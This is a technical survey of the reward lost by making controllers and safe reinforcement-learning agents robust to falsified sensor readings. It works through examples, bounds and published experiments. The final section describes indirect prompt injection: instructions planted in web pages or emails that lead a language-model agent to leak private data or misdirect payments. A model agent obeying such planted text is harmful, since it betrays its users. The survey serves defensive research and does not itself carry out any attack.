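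A system with one dimension makes this concrete. Let A, B, the noise variance and both cost weights equal 1, so that x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t + δ_t, and let the controller apply u = −kx. Its average cost without an attack is (1 + k²)/(k(2 − k)). If there is no noise and k is at most 1, the worst attack is a constant push, which costs 1 + 1/k² for each unit of squared push. The equations that Lee, Zhang and colleagues published in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) give the best k for each λ:

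| λ | Best k | Cost without an attack | Extra cost | Damage per unit of squared push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.618 | 1.618 | none | 3.62 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 1.625 | 0.4% | 3.25 |
| 4.2 | 0.750 | 1.667 | 3.0% | 2.78 |
| 2.9 | 0.833 | 1.743 | 7.7% | 2.44 |
| Approaching 2 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 23.6% | 2.00 |

The first reductions in damage add very little to the ordinary cost. Raising k from 0.618 to 0.667 reduces the damage by 10% and raises that cost by only 0.4%, while minimizing the damage raises it by 24%.

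The extra cost depends heavily on how strongly actions affect the state. If each action has half as much effect (B = 0.5), the extra cost at λ = 10 rises from 0.4% to 6.6%. Lee and colleagues proved similar bounds for estimating a state from noisy measurements, where the result depends on how easy the state is to observe. In their simulations, weak control and poor observation together made the trade-off worse.

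### False readings instead of pushes

Falsified observations can have a very different effect in the same system. The following calculation is not in either paper by Lee and colleagues. Set B back to 1 and suppose that the adversary stops pushing and instead adds an error e_t, of size at most ε, to each reading. The ordinary controller applies u = −0.618(x + e). Without noise, the cost of each step is then exactly

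$$x_t^2+u_t^2=1.618\,\big(x_t^2-x_{t+1}^2\big)+e_t^2$$

Over many steps the terms in brackets cancel, so false readings add at most ε² to the average cost. If the adversary can't foresee the noise, the average cost is at most 1.618 + ε².

No controller can guarantee a lower cost. In one case, the adversary always adds ε to the reading. In another, the true state is 2ε higher and the adversary always subtracts ε. The readings are identical, so the controller acts identically in both cases. The average cost over the two cases is ε² more than the cost would be if the readings were true, and that cost is at least 1.618. The controller's cost is therefore at least 1.618 + ε² in at least one of the cases.

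The ordinary controller is thus already the most robust against false readings, so the agent gives up no reward for robustness, even though the best action is different in every state. This exact result depends on A being 1, meaning the state stays where it is when nothing acts on it, so it may not hold for systems that drift or fall over by themselves.

Preparing for pushes can even make false readings more harmful. Up to k = 1, a controller that reacts more strongly to its readings withstands the worst push better, but it also reacts more strongly to errors in those readings. At k = 1, an adversary who alternates between adding and subtracting ε raises the average cost by 5ε², five times as much as it could with the ordinary controller.

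## Why are safety constraints harder to keep than reward?

The best safe policy usually goes right up to the safety limit, so slightly falsifying what the agent sees can push it over the limit. The same change may barely reduce its reward.

The track runs from 0 to 1.5, and the robot's reward is the position x where it stops. Crossing a line at x = 1 has a cost of 1, and the robot's expected cost must not exceed a threshold of κ = 0.1. The robot reads its position from a sensor, and an adversary can shift every reading by up to 0.05.

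With accurate readings, the robot does best by drawing a random number before it sets off. In 10% of runs it drives to the end of the track and earns 1.5. In the other 90% it stops when the sensor shows 1. An attack changes the averages as follows:

| Sensor readings | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.050 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 too high | 1.005 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 too low | 1.095 | 1.0 |

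The attacks change the reward by about 4%, but one of them increases the cost tenfold. Lowering the readings by a millionth would raise the cost just as much, because the robot would still cross the line in every run.

The earlier limit on lost reward, which shrinks to zero with the budget, relied on values that change gradually with position. Here the cost jumps at the line. Even if the cost grew gradually beyond the line, so that a tiny shift added only a tiny cost, the robot would still exceed the threshold because it was already using its whole allowance.

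### Why the best policy uses its whole allowance

Liu and colleagues call a problem tempting if some policy earns more than the best safe policy. Any such policy must break the constraint, because no safe policy can earn more than the best one. On the track, one tempting policy is to drive to the end every time, which earns 1.5 at a cost of 1.

They then proved that the best safe policy in a tempting problem has an expected cost of exactly κ. Suppose its cost were some lower number C. Take a tempting policy, whose cost C′ must be above κ, and follow it with probability

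$$\alpha=\frac{\kappa-C}{C'-C}$$

and the supposedly best policy the rest of the time. The mixture's expected cost is exactly κ, so it is safe, and it earns more than the policy that was supposed to be best. That is a contradiction. On the track, always stopping at 1 has a cost of 0 and always driving to the end has a cost of 1, so α is 0.1.

To follow such a mixture, the agent has to draw a random number at the start and remember the result for the whole run. A policy that looks only at the current observation has no memory, so Liu and colleagues proved the lemma for a larger class of policies that also carry a stored value. They add that the larger class is not always necessary. With finitely many states and actions, for example, a memoryless policy can take each action in each state as often as the mixture does, so it has the same expected reward and cost. The larger class matters more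 when the developer considers only deterministic policies or networks of a fixed size.

The best safe policy already has the highest expected cost the constraint allows, so any attack that raises that cost breaks the constraint. The lemma doesn't guarantee that such an attack exists, because the policy might ignore the observations that the adversary can falsify.

It also doesn't show how much reward a policy must give up to be robust. On the track, the best robustly safe policy still drives to the end in 10% of runs and otherwise stops at a reading of 0.95. Without an attack, it earns 1.005 on average, which is 0.045 less than the ordinary policy. In general, the lost reward is 0.9 times the attack budget, so it becomes tiny as the budget shrinks, while the ordinary policy's safety cost under attack stays at 1. An ordinary policy can therefore be extremely fragile even when a robust one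 would earn almost as much.

### Attacks that raise reward

Liu and colleagues point out that an adversary who raises an agent's reward can be more dangerous than one who tries to lower it, as adversaries do in ordinary reinforcement learning. On the track, readings that are too low lead the robot to drive further, which raises both its reward and its safety cost.

The same thing happens in any tempting problem. An agent acting on falsified observations behaves like some other policy acting on the true states. If that policy earns more reward than the best safe policy, it is a tempting policy and therefore unsafe. An attack that raises reward this way is also hard to notice. An operator would probably investigate a delivery vehicle that kept arriving late, but might not worry about one that arrived early.

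This argument holds only if the reward under attack exceeds that of the best safe policy. A cautious agent may earn less than that policy, so an attack can raise its reward without making it unsafe. Suppose the robot must never cross the line and always stops at a reading of 0.95. An attack that lowers its readings by 0.05 raises its reward from 0.95 to 1, but the robot still doesn't cross the line.

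Conversely, an attack can lower reward without affecting safety, as the readings that were too high did. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) argues that the worst attack on the reward and the worst attack on the constraint may also differ when an adversary disturbs an agent's surroundings instead of its observations. Many methods train an agent to maximise its reward minus λ times its cost against one adversary who tries to minimise the same quantity, which may not prepare the agent for both attacks. For the ordinary policy on the track, this adversary chooses the attack that leaves safety unaffected if λ is below 0.1 and the dangerous one if λ is above it.

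Liu and colleagues therefore also consider an adversary who maximises the cost directly. If an agent's expected cost stays within κ under that adversary, it stays within κ under every other allowed attack, and random attacks are no stronger than deterministic ones. But this guarantee requires finding the worst attack. When the policy is a neural network, the usual search follows the gradient of an estimated cost and may miss the worst attack, as can happen with attacks on image classifiers.

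### How much cost can an attack add?

Liu and colleagues also derived a limit on the damage, which depends on how smoothly the policy responds to its observations. Suppose that moving an observation by a distance d changes the probability of any set of actions by at most L times d. An adversary with budget ε can then change these probabilities by at most Lε. If the policy is safe without an attack, its expected cost under attack is at most

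$$\kappa+2\,C_m H\,(L\epsilon)\,\big(1+4\gamma H\,(L\epsilon)\big)\,\big(p+\gamma H\big),\qquad H=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

C_m is the highest possible cost of one step, γ is again the discount factor, H is roughly the number of future steps that matter, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step from anywhere.

They call the bound tight because the added cost disappears when L or ε is zero. That makes it exact for an agent that ignores its observations or has no adversary, but it can be far off in every other case. With the discount factor of 0.995 from their experiments and a C_m of 1, no policy can have a total cost above 200. The bound passes that figure once an attack can change action probabilities by about 0.13 percentage points:

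| Largest change in action probabilities (Lε) | Added cost allowed by the published bound | Added cost allowed by a simpler bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 8.6 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 points | 144 | 33 |
| 1 point | 7,168 | 134 |
| 5 points | 163,200 | 183 |

The last column comes from a short argument that is not in the paper. Compare an attacked agent with an unattacked one that starts in the same state, and match their random choices as closely as possible. At each step they choose different actions with probability at most Lε. Until they first differ, their costs are equal, and from then on the attacked agent can incur at most C_m/(1 − γ) more. Adding up the possible times of the first difference gives

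$$\text{added cost}\;\le\;\frac{L\epsilon}{1-\gamma+\gamma L\epsilon}\cdot\frac{C_m}{1-\gamma}$$

This bound never exceeds the maximum possible cost, but it is close to the maximum even when Lε is only a few percentage points. With a discount factor of 0.995, about 200 steps matter, so a 5% chance of a changed action at each step makes at least one change almost certain. Both bounds allow for a single changed action leading to continuous violations, and they can't account for an agent that would recover.

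Liu and colleagues read the term p as a reason for the agent to keep its distance from danger. That is sensible advice, but p barely changes the bound here, since it is at most 1 and is added to 199. The bound is also useless for a deterministic policy with continuous actions, such as steering angles. If a slightly different observation leads to a slightly different angle, the probability of the old angle drops from 100% to 0%, so no finite L exists.

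### A limit that must never be broken

A limit on expected cost may suit energy use or wear on a machine, but it works poorly for collisions with people, because it lets the robot on the track cross the line in 10% of runs. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, set a stricter requirement. The agent must never enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, whatever sequence of falsified observations the adversary chooses within the budget. They define unsafe states by the true situation, such as a car's distance from an obstacle, because it makes little sense to define safety in terms of camera pixels.

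The "worst-case" constraint of Xu and colleagues limits only the expected total cost under the worst attack, so an agent can meet it and still exceed the limit in some runs.

Now suppose the robot on the track must never cross the line. With accurate readings, it would stop at 1. Because an attack could alter its readings, it has to stop when they show 0.95, in case it is already at 1. Even when nobody attacks, its reward is 0.95 instead of 1.

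A cleverer policy can't avoid this loss. Suppose nobody attacks in one run, while in another the robot starts 0.05 further along and the adversary subtracts 0.05 from every reading. The robot gets identical readings throughout both runs, so even with memory it moves identically and ends up 0.05 further along in the second. To stay behind the line in the second run, it must stop at 0.95 or earlier in the first.

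The argument holds only if the robot could have started at either position. If its exact starting point were known and it could count its wheel turns precisely, it wouldn't need the sensor.

A second sensor that the adversary cannot affect can remove the loss. If that sensor is exact, the robot uses it alone and stops at 1. If its error can be as large as 0.01, the robot stops at 0.99 and loses 1%. A switch that trips at the line would be enough, since the second sensor doesn't have to measure position along the whole track.

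Two vulnerable sensors can also remove the loss if the adversary can falsify only one of them and the other is exact. The robot doesn't need to know which sensor is exact. It stops when the higher reading reaches 1. Since one sensor is always right, the robot's true position is never beyond the higher reading. Without an attack, both sensors show 1 at the line and the robot loses no reward. It loses reward only when the adversary raises a reading. For example, if the adversary raises one reading by 0.05, the robot stops at 0.95.

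One can also ask how large a budget a given policy withstands. For a robot that stops at a reading of c, the limit is 1 − c. For neural networks, Wu and colleagues say that finding the exact limit is usually infeasible, so their algorithm computes a budget that is provably safe but may be below the limit. It finds which states the agent could infer from a falsified image and which actions the agent could then take, but it needs a simulator to find where those actions would lead.

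### When safety costs nothing

The track example suggests several conditions under which the price of robustness is zero. These conditions follow from the definition of that price and do not come from the papers discussed here.

Guaranteeing safety under attack takes away no reward if the constraint does not bind even under attack, as when all the delivery robot's parcels were in the middle of the yard. A constraint that binds only under attack still reduces reward. If the reward on the track peaks at 0.98 and falls on either side, the ordinary best policy is safe with accurate readings, but an attack can take the robot to 1.03. The robot must then stop at 0.95 and give up the extra reward it would have gained by going on to 0.98.

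Liu and colleagues exclude problems that aren't tempting, reasoning that an agent can solve them by maximising reward and ignoring the constraint. This is true only when the agent's observations are accurate.

Robustness also requires no loss of reward if the agent can always recover the true state, which it can when any two reachable states are more than 2ε apart. For example, suppose the robot can stop only at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and takes readings only at those stops. If the error is at most 0.05, a reading of 0.95 means the robot must be at 1. The agent replaces each reading with the nearest reachable state and then follows the ordinary best policy. The distance classifier for r-separated classes uses the same idea.

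Finally, robustness doesn't reduce capability if some optimal safe policy ignores everything the adversary can falsify. Examples include the robot with an exact trusted sensor and an agent with a fixed sequence of actions that always works. It is enough for the policy to act the same way in all states that the adversary can make look alike, a condition that resembles the consistency assumption of Li and colleagues.

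Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, worked out how much a task depends on its sensors. In their example of a drone flying among obstacles, even a very noisy sensor is good enough if the same manoeuvre always avoids them, but if the gap could be anywhere, a poor sensor limits how well any policy can do.

For a task with a single decision, let q be the success rate of the best action chosen blindly, and let I be the number of bits of information that the sensor gives about the state. The success rate p of any policy must satisfy

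$$p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;I$$

Suppose the sensor gives 0.1 bits of information. If the drone has to choose between left and right, and a blind choice would be correct half the time, no policy can succeed more than about 68% of the time. If a blind choice would succeed 95% of the time, the formula sets no limit below 100%. The theorem covers random errors with known probabilities, and an adversary who picks the errors could do more damage. But neither kind of error affects a policy that succeeds without using the sensor.

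These conditions do not cover every case. The robot with two vulnerable sensors uses both and can't always recover its true position, yet it loses no reward by being robust, because the readings disagree whenever somebody attacks. On the track, robustness reduces reward because an attack can produce exactly the readings the robot would get when nobody is attacking.

### Safety margins in planning and control

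Engineers dealt with similar losses before anyone studied them in learning agents. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) studies linear optimisation problems where the numbers in the constraints may be wrong. The planner chooses a number Γ, and the plan meets the constraints as long as no more than Γ of the uncertain numbers take their worst values. The "price" is how much this protection lowers the best value the plan can achieve.

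A smaller Γ gives a cheaper plan, and it may be safe enough if the errors are random. Bertsimas and Sim proved that if n errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, a constraint fails with probability at most

$$e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$$

Suppose a delivery run has 100 legs, and each may take up to one minute more or less than planned. Guaranteeing the deadline takes 100 spare minutes. With 30 spare minutes, the run is late at most 1.1% of the time, but only if the delays partly cancel. An adversary who delays every leg by a minute would make the run 70 minutes late. Planning for a limited number of errors still makes sense if the adversary can reach only a few components, as with the robot whose adversary can falsify one of its two sensors.

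For machines that move continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function, which is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A filter allows the ordinary controller's commands unless they would make h fall too fast. The permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero at the edge, so a machine that starts inside the region never leaves it. On the track, h is 1 − x, and the filter might limit the robot's speed to 1 − x, so the robot slows down as it approaches the line.

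The guarantee assumes that the machine knows its state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, added a margin for measurement error. If x̂ is the estimated state and u the action, the filter requires

$$\dot h(\hat x,u)\;\ge\;-\alpha\big(h(\hat x)\big)+\epsilon\,\big(c_1+c_2\|u\|\big)$$

The left side is the estimated rate at which h changes, and α sets how fast h may fall. The constants c₁ and c₂ measure how much an error in position can distort the condition. On the track, c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 0, so the speed limit becomes 1 − x̂ − ε. With ε = 0.05, the robot slows to a halt as the reading approaches 0.95, so this general method gives the same 5% loss as the direct calculation. When ε is zero, the condition becomes the ordinary one.

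If c₂ is positive, the effect of an action on h depends on where the machine is, and the margin grows with the size of the action. When the error is too large, there may be no action that satisfies the condition. Dean and colleagues showed that an error is tolerable if the machine's actions affect h strongly enough, or if the machine would move safely without any action. This test is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it doesn't prove that robust safety is impossible. When no action satisfies the condition, engineers often let the filter violate it at a penalty, and the machine may then leave the safe region.

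Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, which had to keep its tilt within limits while its sensor reported a tilt 0.2 too low. The ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe region, but the robust filter kept it inside. The robust filter also worked when the Segway estimated its tilt from camera images, using a model trained on 800 labelled pictures. In that run the error reached 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 the filter allowed for. The tests compare safety and do not measure how much the margin reduced performance.

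Some later methods protect performance by weakening the guarantee. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes filters that keep a machine inside the original safe region when errors are small, but only inside a larger region when errors exceed a certain size. Similarly, when readings on the track are 0.05 too low, the ordinary filter lets the robot approach 1.05. That may be acceptable if there are 5 centimetres of empty floor beyond the line, but not if there is a wall. Larger margins improve the guarantee, but very large ones can make the controller's commands change sharply in response to tiny changes in the state.

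The margin can also be larger than the error requires, and then the method causes some of the lost performance. For straight boundaries like the line on the track, *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) shows how to calculate the necessary margin exactly. Obstacles are harder because, if one is straight ahead and a robot doesn't know which side of it is closer, steering left is correct for only some of the robot's possible positions.

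Rober, Jia and How (2026) found in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* that when a robot can only estimate its position, filters that look for one action to suit every possible position become too cautious. Filters that use the estimated position and add a margin tend to allow collisions as the error grows. Their filter assumes the worst position when it predicts how the robot would move by itself, but uses the estimated position to decide which way to steer. A further check can confirm that the chosen action is safe for every possible position, although some actions will not pass.

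They also trained a neural network to shrink the margin wherever simulated runs showed that the robot had room to spare. In simulations, both versions prevented collisions, while the other robust filters either allowed them or were too cautious. The learned version also guided a four-legged robot through obstacles despite position errors that caused the robot to hit one when it used an ordinary filter. The learned version was less cautious than the version without learning, so part of the original margin was unnecessary in these tests. But the learned version has no formal guarantee, so it is unsuitable on its own for a limit that the robot must never break.

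## How much reward do robustly safe agents lose in experiments?

Robustly safe agents lose anywhere from almost none of their reward to more than half. Liu and colleagues trained simulated robots to obey a safety limit while an adversary falsified their sensor readings. Without an attack, these robots earned 10% to 56% less reward than robots with ordinary safety training. Robots trained with a newer method lost 7% to 17% on similar tasks. Both methods were tested only against particular attacks, so stronger attacks might still make the robots break the limit.

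### Six simulated tasks

The experiments used a car, a drone and a legged robot called an ant. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for the distance it covers towards a faraway target. Each step above its speed limit adds 1 to the run's cost, as does each step outside the side boundaries. In the Circle tasks, described in the first section, the route with the highest reward leaves the safe region. The expected cost of a run, which lasts 100 to 300 steps, must not exceed 5.

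Ordinary safe training subtracts a penalty for unsafe behavior from the reward and raises the penalty whenever the agent exceeds the safety limit. Robust training does the same while an attacker falsifies the agent's readings. The attacker picks the false reading that a neural network estimates will lead to the most unsafe behavior. It can change the readings only slightly at first and more as training continues, because a strong attacker early on would stop the agent from exploring.

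Liu and colleagues trained each agent five times from different random starts and tested each result on 50 runs. The budget was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. "Robust" in the table means trained against the cost-maximising attacker:

| Task | Reward without attack, ordinary | Reward without attack, robust | Loss | Cost under cost-maximising attack, ordinary | Same attack, robust | Cost under reward-maximising attack, robust |
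|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 506 | 10% | 184 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 263 | 24% | 79 | 3.0 | 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 615 | 12% | 66 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 270 | 40% | 39 | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 310 | 56% | 24 | 0.9 | 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 122 | 35% | 67 | 1.9 | 9.0 |

The ordinary agents stayed within the limit in every task when there was no attack, but attacks made them exceed it in all of them, usually by a wide margin. In Car-Run, the attack also raised the ordinary agent's reward from 561 to 625, as one would expect if it made the car speed. Even random errors of the same maximum size pushed the ordinary agents over the limit in four of the six tasks.

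### Why the Circle tasks lose more

The reward formulas explain part of the difference. In the Run tasks, a robot that drives 10% slower earns about 10% less. In the Circle tasks, the main part of the reward for each step is

$$\frac{x v_y-y v_x}{1+\big|\sqrt{x^2+y^2}-R\big|}$$

where (x, y) is the robot's position, v_x and v_y are its speeds in the two directions, and R is the radius of the target circle. Suppose R is 6 and the robot circles the centre at a speed of 1. On the circle it earns 6 per step. One unit further in, the top of the fraction falls to 5 and the bottom rises to 2, so it earns 2.5. Retreating from the edge of the safe region can therefore lose a lot of reward.

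This probably doesn't explain the size of the losses, though. In the same example, retreating by only 0.05 lowers the reward by less than 6%. If the robot's position readings use the same units as the circle, a margin as wide as the budget would lower the reward by far less than 40%. False readings of speed or direction may require a wider margin, since they can send the robot the wrong way for several steps. Poor training may also account for some of the loss, and the experiments don't separate these explanations.

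### Why smoothing kept reward but not safety

Liu and colleagues also tried the smoothing penalty that Zhang and colleagues had designed for agents without safety constraints. It preserved reward well, with a gain in one task, losses of at most 5% in four others, and a 15% loss in Drone-Circle. But the smoothed agents' cost under the stronger of the two attacks ranged from 14 to 126.

The smoothed agent trains without an attacker, so its safety cost is measured only when its observations are accurate. That cost is already below the limit, so the agent has no incentive to stay further from the boundary. Smoothing reduces its reaction to a false reading, but near the boundary even a small reaction may be enough to cross it. Training against an attacker instead measures the cost of runs with falsified observations and penalises the agent for it.

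Smoothing could in principle guarantee safety if the policy hardly reacted to its readings, but a robot that barely responds to its sensors can't steer round a circle. Under the simpler damage bound in the previous section, to guarantee an added cost of at most 5 in a Circle task, false readings could change the action probabilities by no more than about 0.013 percentage points. These robots draw each action from a Gaussian distribution, so the average command could shift by only about 0.03% of the distribution's standard deviation.

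In another variant, Liu and colleagues applied the smoothing penalty to the false readings that a reward-maximising attacker would choose. In Drone-Run and Ant-Circle, the agents then earned a reward of less than 1. They broke no safety constraints, but only because they did practically nothing. Their explanation is that the false readings show a more promising situation than the one the agent is really in, and the penalty makes the agent treat the two alike, so it never learns to earn the higher reward.

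### How much of the loss was necessary?

Robustly safe agents probably lose less reward in Car-Run than the table suggests. Smoothing against the cost-maximising attacker produced a car that earned 552 without an attack, 1.6% less than the ordinary car. Its average cost was 3.3 under the cost-maximising attack and 2.7 under the reward-maximising one. Both are within the limit of 5, but costs varied a lot between runs, so the margin isn't certain. The car in the table lost 10% because it stayed so far from the limit that its cost under attack was about zero, which the task didn't require.

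A different training algorithm, FOCOPS, gives similar evidence for Car-Circle. A FOCOPS agent trained against the reward-maximising attacker earned a reward of 306 without an attack, slightly more than the 304 of its ordinary counterpart, and its cost under both attacks stayed below 2. However, the ordinary FOCOPS agent was weak, and the robust one still earned 32% less than the best ordinary agent in the table, which earned 447. The robust agent in the table earned only 270, so at least 8 percentage points of its 40% loss came from poor optimisation.

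Because the training objective scores reward under attack, nothing in it favours the policy that earns most on quiet days.

However, full safety might require giving up more reward than the robust agents did. They exceeded the limit under the reward-maximising attack in five of the six tasks. In every task, the cost-maximising attack produced less cost than the reward-maximising one. An exact cost-maximising attack would produce at least as much cost as any other, so the learned one missed the worst case, and the agents had trained against too weak an attacker. Agents trained against the reward-maximising attacker lost 11% to 49% of their reward and stayed within the limit under both attacks in only three tasks.

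The table therefore shows only that current methods can make agents much safer against these attacks, usually with a substantial loss of reward. It doesn't set an upper or lower limit on how much reward agents must lose to be robust.

### Attacks that build up over time

Xu and colleagues tested agents in 2026 against falsifications that have to develop gradually. If p_t is the falsification at step t, the attacker must keep to

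$$\|p_t-p_{t-1}\|\le\bar\epsilon_t,\qquad \bar\epsilon_t=\bar\epsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\|p_{t-1}\|$$

so larger falsifications allow larger changes later. Suppose the first change can be at most 0.01 and α is 0.1. An attacker who always pushes in the same direction passes 0.05 on the fourth step, so the restriction soon matters little.

Their method, TCRL, has no separate attacker during training. It estimates the worst future cost directly, using the rule

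$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'\in\Omega(s')}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

where c is the cost of the current step, s′ is the next state, γ discounts later costs, and Ω(s′) contains every action that the policy might take if somebody falsified its reading of s′. (The training formula printed in the paper takes a minimum instead of a maximum, presumably by mistake.) The constraint then applies to this worst-case estimate. Two further rules make the agent's rewards harder to predict, in case an attacker tries to learn from them. Without those rules, the agents earned 8% to 29% less under attack.

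These are the results for ten random starts, with 50 runs each. "Adversarially trained" means trained with Liu and colleagues' cost-maximising attacker:

| Task | Reward lost without attack, adversarially trained | Reward lost without attack, TCRL | Cost under gradual attack, adversarially trained | Cost under gradual attack, TCRL | Cost under cost-maximising attack, TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
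| Ball-Circle | 31% | 17% | 25.3 | 3.8 | 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 11% | 9% | 29.3 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 12% | 8% | 2.8 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 6% | 7% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

TCRL lost less reward than adversarial training in three of the four tasks, and its safety cost under the gradual attack was lower in all four. But the attack was a poor test. It was designed to lower the agent's reward and raise its cost, with more weight on reward. Against TCRL, it raised the reward in every task, for example from 760 to 900 in Car-Run, and hardly raised the cost, so by its own objective it did worse than leaving the readings unchanged.

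The older cost-maximising attack did more damage. By Liu and colleagues' limit of 5, TCRL would fail under it in three of the four tasks. This also casts doubt on the idea that gradual attacks are inherently more dangerous. Xu and colleagues hold both attackers to the same maximum falsification, so requiring one to change gradually only removes options. When the gradual attack did more harm, as it did to the adversarially trained agents in both Ball tasks, it was probably again because the cost-maximising attack had missed the worst case.

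Xu and colleagues proved that their rule, computed exactly, gives the true worst-case cost. That would certify the cost by proof instead of by searching for attacks. In practice they train a neural network to approximate the result, and the network can underestimate the cost, so the guarantee doesn't cover the trained agents. The frame-by-frame proofs for Pong were easier to obtain because a Pong player has only a few possible moves, and small changes to the picture may not change its choice. A robot's steering command varies continuously, so almost any false reading alters it a little, and a certificate has to account for the consequences of those small errors.

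### Certificates for uncertain dynamics

Researchers have proved more about a different disturbance, in which the agent sees its true situation but doesn't know exactly what its actions will do. More data can reduce that uncertainty, but it can't reduce how far an attacker can falsify the agent's readings.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield, a program that blocks an agent's unsafe choices during and after training. The developer sets the highest acceptable probability of breaking a safety rule, such as 5% for Pacman meeting a ghost. The method then simulates each action in each situation many times, counts the outcomes, and uses standard statistics to estimate a range for each outcome's probability.

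The shield treats the 5% as an allowance that the agent can spend. Let y be what remains of it, and let β(s′) be the smallest risk that the agent can guarantee from a next state s′, even if every probability takes its worst value within its range. Before acting, the agent divides its allowance among the possible next states, giving v(s′) to each. The shield permits the choice only if

$$\mathbb E_{a}\Big[\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\mathbb E_{s'\sim\mu}\,v(s')\Big]\le y\quad\text{and}\quad v(s')\ge\beta(s')\ \text{for every } s'$$

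where P(s, a) is the set of outcome distributions that fit the data.

Suppose an action sometimes leads into a corridor where the risk is at least 30%, and is otherwise harmless. If it led there in 10 of 100 trials, the 95% range for its probability runs from about 5% to 17.6%. The worst-case risk is then 17.6% × 30%, or 5.3%, which is over the allowance, so the agent can't simply take this action. With 1,000 cases in 10,000 trials, the top of the range falls to 10.6% and the worst-case risk to 3.2%. The shield then permits the action, and the agent can earn any reward beyond the corridor.

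Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, every policy that the shield allows is safe. In their experiments this holds with 95% confidence. They also proved that an exactly computed shield doesn't reduce the reward available to policies that are safe under every model within the ranges, at least when the shield has access to the whole state. Any reward the agent loses is therefore due to limited data, and under further conditions the loss shrinks towards zero as samples accumulate.

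In six small simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action, shielded agents earned less when samples were few and came close to agents with an exactly known model when samples were plentiful. The results appear as curves, without exact figures for the loss. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left too much uncertainty for any shield to meet the safety requirement. Agents whose shields treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned more, but frequently violated the safety threshold at small and moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a 95% safety rate, so the proof is the main reason to trust the shields.

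The method needs a finite description of everything relevant to safety. For Pacman, this description had 4,624 states after the researchers left out the coins. A robot with many joints would need many more states or a coarser description.

Less careful shields can also reduce task performance by interfering with the agent. Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani described an agent that hands control to a separate safety policy whenever danger seems close (*Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). The safety policy retreats, the ordinary policy returns to the same spot, and the agent can go back and forth without ever finishing its task. They point out that this may be acceptable for an expensive robot waiting for rescue. Their tests covered tampered actions and altered dynamics, but not false readings.

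### A benchmark across many disturbances

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared robust training methods under 273 combinations of disturbance and severity, testing altered observations, actions and dynamics separately. In the main comparison, the robust methods scored an average of 10.3 points higher than ordinary ones under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points higher under the most severe, on a scale that sets two reference scores for each task at 0 and 100. These averages cover only the disturbances tested and don't guarantee similar results under others. They also don't measure how much reward a method gives up without disturbances.

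Methods designed for one disturbance weren't always the best at handling it, and success against uncertain dynamics doesn't guarantee success against altered observations, or the reverse. Among methods that learn by interacting with their environment, the one that did best under altered observations combined an observation attacker, a smoothing penalty and a memory of the last 100 steps, but it had no safety constraint.

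The library's two methods with safety constraints both target uncertain dynamics. One, SPiDR, simulates each action under several versions of the physics and adds a penalty when the outcomes differ. Chen and colleagues tested it on a robot arm that had to open a drawer without straining its joints. SPiDR's task performance was 99.6%, and it stayed within the safety limit in 84% of runs. A method trained on varied physics without a safety constraint performed equally well but never stayed within the limit.

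Performance did not measurably drop under the constraint on this task, perhaps because the arm can open the drawer without going near its joint limits. Both methods had trained on varied physics, so the comparison doesn't show whether that training itself reduced performance. SPiDR still exceeded the limit in 16% of runs.

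## Do language-model agents lose usefulness when they resist planted instructions?

Language-model agents that resist planted instructions can lose anywhere from almost none to more than half of their usefulness. The loss depends partly on the defence and partly on whether the task requires the agent to act on what it reads.

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model uses tools, such as a search engine or an email account, to carry out a task. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent should treat as data, such as a web page or an incoming email. If the agent obeys them, it may leak private information or send money to the wrong person.

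### Planted text as a false observation

A planted instruction changes what an agent reads, but not what the user wants or how much money is in the user's account. An agent that acts on it does something that would be right only if the text were true or came from the user.

A norm measures how much an adversary has changed an image or a sensor reading. Text has no comparable measure. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while adding a hundred words about the weather may not affect the task. Someone who controls a web page can also write anything on it, so a threat model that limits the number of changed words would exclude many realistic attacks.

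When testing agents, researchers usually limit which text the attacker controls. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker add text to a document but not change the user's request, the model or the surrounding software. Tests also limit how hard the attacker may search for text that works. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) allows up to 800 attempts per task. As with image classifiers, passing such a test doesn't prove that an agent is robust.

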